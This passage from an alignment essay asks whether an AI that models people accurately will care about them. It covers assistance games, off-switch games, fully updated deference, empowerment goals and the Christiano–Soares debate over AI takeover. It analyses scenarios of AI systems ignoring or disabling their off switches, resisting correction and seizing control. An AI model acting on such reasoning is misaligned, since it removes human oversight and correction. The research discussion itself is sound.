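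Developers could try to create the link deliberately by training a model to represent itself and other agents in similar ways. If it represented harm to a user much as it represented harm to itself, it might avoid both. But too much overlap would cause other problems. In the Sally-Anne task, a child who assumes that Sally shares their beliefs wrongly predicts that she will look in the box. Similarly, an assistant that assumed a user shared its wants could work hard on things the user didn't want. It would have to keep its beliefs and wants separate from the user's while still caring how the user fared. And if developers have to train this overlap into a model, accurate modeling doesn't produce it automatically.

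### Concepts learned early

Carlsmith's more limited claim is easier to defend. He accepts that an AI can know what helpfulness and honesty are without being motivated by them. But language models learn such concepts very early, from human text, before developers train them to act as assistants. When later training rewards helpful behavior, the model already has a concept of helpfulness that its motives can form around.

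He contrasts this with natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes. They couldn't have acquired that as a goal, because nobody had the concept until recently. They acquired other desires, such as those for food and sex, that usually had the same effect. An AI that already has a concept of honesty might be more likely to end up valuing honesty itself, rather than a substitute that happened to earn the same rewards.

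On this account, understanding people doesn't restrain an agent directly, but it makes it easier for training to produce a restrained agent. The timing also matters, because a chess program that learned about people only after its goals were settled would have had no concepts of people available when its motives formed. A successor trained without human text would have the same problem, so lacking a model of humans at the start of training is more worrying than losing one at the end.

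Carlsmith gives some evidence that this is happening. Fairly simple training has made assistants behave well in many situations they were not trained on, and researchers who look inside models often find concepts that people recognize, although they may tend to notice those and miss the stranger ones. He also thinks it quite plausible that current AIs' motives would turn out to be alien if we understood them. A model might behave well because the concept of honesty is central to its motives, or because it has learned what its graders reward.

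Carlsmith disagrees with the assumption that only concern for people could make a powerful AI safe. An AI might refuse to deceive its users or seize control because it rejects those actions, even if it doesn't share our hopes for the long-term future. A bank teller who would never steal can be safe to leave with the money without caring much about the customers. Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives could be stranger and the AI still safe if its safety depends on such refusals rather than on concern for outcomes, because the refusals only have to hold up in the situations the AI meets.

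This weakens the second reply, which overlooks restraints that are neither concern nor fear. But an AI that also wants something badly may look for the permitted action closest to the forbidden one. An AI that refuses to lie to residents might publish the water forecasts in a format nobody reads. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and says relying on such refusals in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

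### Would a very small amount of concern be enough?

An AI might care about people only a little. Christiano and Soares have debated whether that is likely and how much it would help. Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He thinks that share is more than one millionth for humans. People kill cows when it serves some purpose, but many also care slightly about what the cows want and would not kill them if they gained nothing by it.

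Such a tiny share could be enough because sparing people would take so few resources. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would add at most a billionth to an AI's resources. If so, an AI willing to devote a millionth of its resources to people would be willing to give up at least a thousand times what it would take to leave them alive.

He argues that an AI might have this much kindness partly because humans, the only intelligent species we know, are at least slightly kind to the weak. Human preferences are a messy mix of many parts, and the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one part will favor people. A very small amount of kindness also takes so few resources that competition would hardly select against it. And AIs learn by imitating people who are sometimes kind, in a setting where acting kindly is usually rewarded.

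Christiano finds one objection somewhat persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and might have removed it if it had kept shaping us as we became smarter. Developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable, so training might remove their kindness. But he thinks this would happen only if being kind hurt the AI's performance in training. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He objects mainly to the confidence of people who put the chance that it would kill everyone close to 100 percent.

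Soares agrees that if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would take that form. He says that he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. He would be acting out of a sort of kindness, but the fish would get what he valued instead of what they wanted. An AI's small concern for people might likewise get mixed up with its other preferences.

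Yudkowsky and Soares give many examples of how an AI that came close to caring about people could still go wrong. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might preserve humanity but edit people to suit its tastes, just as conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations, not predictions, because they expect the AI would never get even this close to caring about people.

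Christiano would have to show that training tends to leave an AI with some concern for existing people and what they themselves want, and that this concern survives as the AI becomes more capable. Human kindness is some evidence for the first claim, but it comes from a single species, and Soares doubts that even humans have this kind of concern. He thinks we want to help weaker creatures but also to change them in ways we prefer.

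Soares would have to show that nearly every form of slight concern would leave people dead or badly off. A long list of bad possibilities doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show how likely each one is. Several of the examples also leave people alive, which is better than Soares expects. Christiano makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's list of the accidents that made humans kind. If so many different things can lead to kindness, AI training seems more likely to include at least one of them.

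Soares grants that a superintelligence could work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, but he doubts that its small share of concern would be directed at satisfying those wishes.

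## Would an AI that cares about people keep its model of them accurate?

A man whose mother has dementia may keep trying to work out what upsets her, even though she can no longer help or harm him. An AI can understand people without caring about them, but one that did care could have the same kind of reason to keep modeling them after it stopped needing them. Whether it kept its model accurate would depend on how much it cared and whether it thought it had anything left to learn.

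### What concern adds to the value of a forecast

In the reservoir example, heavy pumping was worth 100 to the AI, minus a loss L if the town resisted, which had a 0.3 chance of happening. Using the lake was worth 80. With L at 10, a forecast of whether the town would resist was worth nothing to an indifferent AI.

Suppose that residents resist in exactly those summers when heavy pumping would do them 40 units of harm, and that the AI gives this harm a weight of 0.5. If it pumps in such a summer, it loses 10 through the resistance and counts the harm as a further loss of 20, for a total loss of 30. Pumping is then worth only 70 to it, so the lake is the better choice, and a perfect forecast is worth 0.3 × (30 − 20) = 3.

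| Weight the AI gives to the town's harm | Effective loss when the town resists | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 50 | 9 |

This would still be true if the town lost the rest of its power. If resistance did the AI no damage, an AI that gave the harm full weight would still count a loss of 40, and the forecast would still be worth 6.

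An AI with a weight of 0.25 still cares somewhat, since it counts the harm as a loss of 10. But that loss is too small to make the lake a better choice than pumping, so the AI has no use for the forecast. If the forecast used resources worth 5, the AI would stop forecasting unless its weight was above about 0.67, so even 0.5 would be too low.

An AI that cares only slightly about people has more reason to forecast harm to them when the harm is larger. At a weight of 0.25, a harm of 100 counts as 25, which raises the effective loss to 35 and the value of the forecast to 4.5. Such an AI might therefore keep watching for disasters while losing track of everyday troubles. The result would also be different if the AI set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, as in Christiano's definition of kindness. Even a tiny share would give it a reason to find out what people want, because the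 answer would change how it spent that share.

The example assumes that resistance reveals harm. Residents who have lost every dispute may stop resisting even when they are doing badly, and a forecast of their resistance would then miss the harm. An AI that cared about them would have to predict harm directly, so it would need to know how they live as well as what they might do to a pump.

### Rewarding an AI for meeting preferences it has to learn

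One way to build concern into an AI is to make people's preferences its goal and have it learn what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game, now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot learns that she wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

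In their example, a woman needs office supplies. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. First she makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. If every value of θ is equally likely and the robot has learned nothing, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. If it knew θ, it would make 90 of her favorite whenever her preference was strong enough, and the supplies it made would be worth about 68 to her on average.

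So learning what she wants is worth up to 18 to the robot, although it hardly needs her. She makes two items while the robot makes 90 or 100, and she cannot punish it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody has to add learning to the robot's goals, because the shared reward already makes learning worthwhile.

The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips and would make two if she were alone. But the robot might conclude from that that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, which would be worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 now, and the robot can infer that she would like 50 of each, which would be worth 50.

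Early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which both sides have to learn to communicate by watching each other's actions.

### When the AI thinks it has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about what people want can also give an AI a reason to let them overrule it. For example, an AI might think a plan has a 60 percent chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing them 10 units of harm. The expected benefit of going ahead is 2 units, but it rises to 6 if the AI lets someone who knows whether the plan is good switch the AI off when it is bad.

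This is the idea behind the off-switch game, a 2017 sequel to the assistance game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's preferences, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem.

The reason to defer weakens as the AI becomes more certain. An AI that is 99 percent sure of its plan expects 9.8 from going ahead. If the person at the switch decides wrongly 5 percent of the time, deferring to her yields 9.4, so the AI does better by ignoring her. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an AI that can get the same information elsewhere may also prefer to disable the switch, learn what it wants to know, and then decide for itself.

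An AI that learns well will eventually resolve its uncertainty. Once it expects to learn nothing more that would change its plans, it no longer has a reason to consult or defer to people. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. A capable AI might foresee this and resist being switched off even before it had finished learning, so that it could act on what it learned later.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to assistance games, an approach Stuart Russell helped invent. In its example, an AI tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is unsure only about the color, so it has a reason to ask people about colors but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

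Defenders of assistance games can reply that this AI started with bad assumptions, because it never considered that people might not want a universe of paperclips. If an AI started with the truth among its possibilities and learned properly, it would be right by the time it stopped asking, and people would lose little when it stopped. This reply is fair, but it depends on the starting assumptions, because an AI that has settled on a wrong model has as little reason to ask as one that has settled on the right one.

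More observation doesn't always correct a wrong assumption. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, notes that an AI that infers people's preferences from their behavior would help a compulsive gambler gamble. If it assumes that people choose what is good for them, every bet makes it more confident that gambling is good for the gambler. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Carey that an AI with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game.

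The original assistance game also treats preferences as fixed, so an AI that had learned them perfectly would have no reason to check again. A better design would assume that people change. Suppose the AI has to reduce the town's water pressure in either the morning or the evening, and choosing the time residents prefer is worth 10 more a year. It asks them once. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that their preference flips, the old answer has a 14 percent chance of being wrong after three years and a 33 percent chance after ten. Asking again after three years would gain 1.4 on average in the first year alone, and asking again after ten would gain 3.3. An AI designed this way would never finish learning about people, though it would ask too rarely if it underestimated how fast they change.

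### Imagining people and asking them

A caring AI with an old model of people might try to compensate by thinking harder about them, but a similar effort didn't help human participants in experiments by Eyal and colleagues. Participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes did slightly worse on tests of understanding others than those who weren't, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.32). When the researchers described various tests of this kind to 336 people, about two thirds predicted that the instruction would improve performance.

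In the first 15 experiments, which used tests such as recognizing emotions in photographs and spotting fake smiles, participants told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and generally took longer to answer. In a version of the Sally-Anne task with a violin, the instruction helped them set aside what they themselves knew. But they had to replace their own view with something else, and what they used was no more accurate.

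The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

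| What the predictor did | Average error | Exactly right, of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of the number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking about everything reduced the average error by 40 percent. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. This is partly due to the design, because the statements had little to do with one another, and anyone who has just heard an answer should be able to predict it. More surprisingly, people couldn't tell how much asking had helped. Their confidence was about the same in every group, and every group greatly overestimated how many answers it had right.

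For an AI, running an old model for longer is much like imagining. It could help the AI use what it already knows, just as Eyal and colleagues suggest that imagining might help a politician remember to consider citizens' views. But more computation wouldn't update the old survey. An AI might judge its own accuracy better than the couples did, but if it didn't, it could care a great deal about the residents and still not notice that it needed to ask them.

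Asking also works less well when the person answering fears the one asking. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, subordinates sent more ambiguous signals than the people in charge of them. Residents who rely on an AI for their water might say they are satisfied when they aren't. To get honest answers, the AI might have to let someone else run the survey and withhold the respondents' names.

### Power with someone to answer to

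Human organizations often try to keep powerful people attentive by making them explain themselves. *Acceleration with steering*, a 2014 paper by Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, compares power to an accelerator and perspective-taking to a steering wheel. In two experiments, combining power with either perspective-taking or accountability made decision makers more likely to explain their decisions candidly and respectfully. In a third, pairs made a decision face to face, with power assigned by role. Combining power with perspective-taking led the pairs to share more of the critical information and decide more accurately.

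This is compatible with the finding that imagining someone's view doesn't make people more accurate. People in the third experiment could talk, and considering the other person's view may have helped mainly by getting them to share what they knew. Some of the same researchers ran the earlier experiments on power and perspective-taking that replicated poorly, so independent replications of these results would be valuable.

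Accountability may not help much with an AI that no longer needs people. A manager depends on whoever can overrule or fire her, which gives her a reason to pay attention to them. An AI would lose that reason once people had no power over it. A caring AI might choose to stay accountable because objections are a good source of information. For example, it could publicly explain its pumping schedule and let the town council veto it. But it would have less reason to do so if it became sure it already knew what the council would say.

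### Making human power the goal

Some researchers would give the AI a goal that doesn't require learning what people want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals they might have.

For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that a person with that goal would achieve it. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she succeeded only half the time, the sum would be 4 × ¼ = 1, and she would have 0 bits. The AI then combines everyone's power, giving the most weight to those who have the least. If two people each have at least one choice between two options, no number of new options for one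 person can make up for taking away the other's last choice.

In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. A robot didn't know which square that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an AI that never forms a belief about what anyone actually wants. It assumes that people's goals could change at any time, so it can't decide that it has finished learning them. The paper says the AI still needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, including how they adapt to what they have seen the AI do.

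An accurate model of people helps the AI decide how many options to offer them. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about e^β − 1 when the probabilities are squared, where β measures how reliably people choose what they intend. That is about 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. If the AI thought β was 3 when it was really 2, it would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the one she wanted only 29 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it had offered 6.

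An AI with this goal would therefore have a lasting reason to model what people can do, but much less reason to model what they want. It might know that residents need water for almost everything without knowing which of them love their gardens. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a way to increase people's influence that requires even less modeling, because the AI only has to identify which actions are people's.

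Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the AI has a convenient but inaccurate model of people. If it overestimated how reliably people choose, its estimate of their power would rise even though they had gained none. Heitzig and Potham also found that such an AI might disable its own pause button if it thought it was greatly empowering people. Together, these problems could leave people unable to stop an AI that was wrong about how much it was helping them.

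The goal also doesn't automatically prevent people from becoming dependent on the AI. Christian discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds and houses people but leaves them unable to live without it, and argues that real care includes helping people become independent. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people, which would give it a reason to prepare them to manage without it.

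### Pairing theory of mind with kindness

In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, Hewson (2024) proposes developing an AI's understanding of people and its concern for them together. The AI would develop theory of mind in stages, learning first to control its own movements, then to recognize the goals behind other people's actions, then to imitate those people, and finally to infer their feelings and beliefs. Its goal would be kindness, which Hewson defines as maximizing the rewards of all known individuals over time. Hewson wants both because an AI that could infer people's thoughts but had other goals might use that ability against them.

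Children start to help others before their theory of mind is complete. Christian describes experiments in which 18-month-olds helped adults who were reaching for something or trying to open a door with their hands full, years before children can pass the Sally-Anne task. An AI might likewise start to care about people while its model of them was still crude, and that concern would give it a reason to improve the model.

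Under Hewson's goal, as in an assistance game, knowing about people would stay useful after the AI stopped needing them. The accuracy of its model would depend on how it estimated their rewards. Hewson assumes that people's rewards and behavior resemble the AI's, so that it can understand them through what it shares with them. That can work well between similar minds. Eyal and colleagues cite a study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if each spouse had assumed that the other agreed with them about everything.

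An AI that doesn't drink or sleep has much less in common with a town's residents than another person does, so it would have to treat any conclusion it drew from its resemblance to them as a first guess and correct it by asking them.

The goal also covers only "known" individuals. Taken literally, it gives no weight to anyone the AI hasn't identified, and no obvious reason to look for them. The AI's model would leave out the two hundred families who moved to town after the last survey, and the AI wouldn't care about them either.
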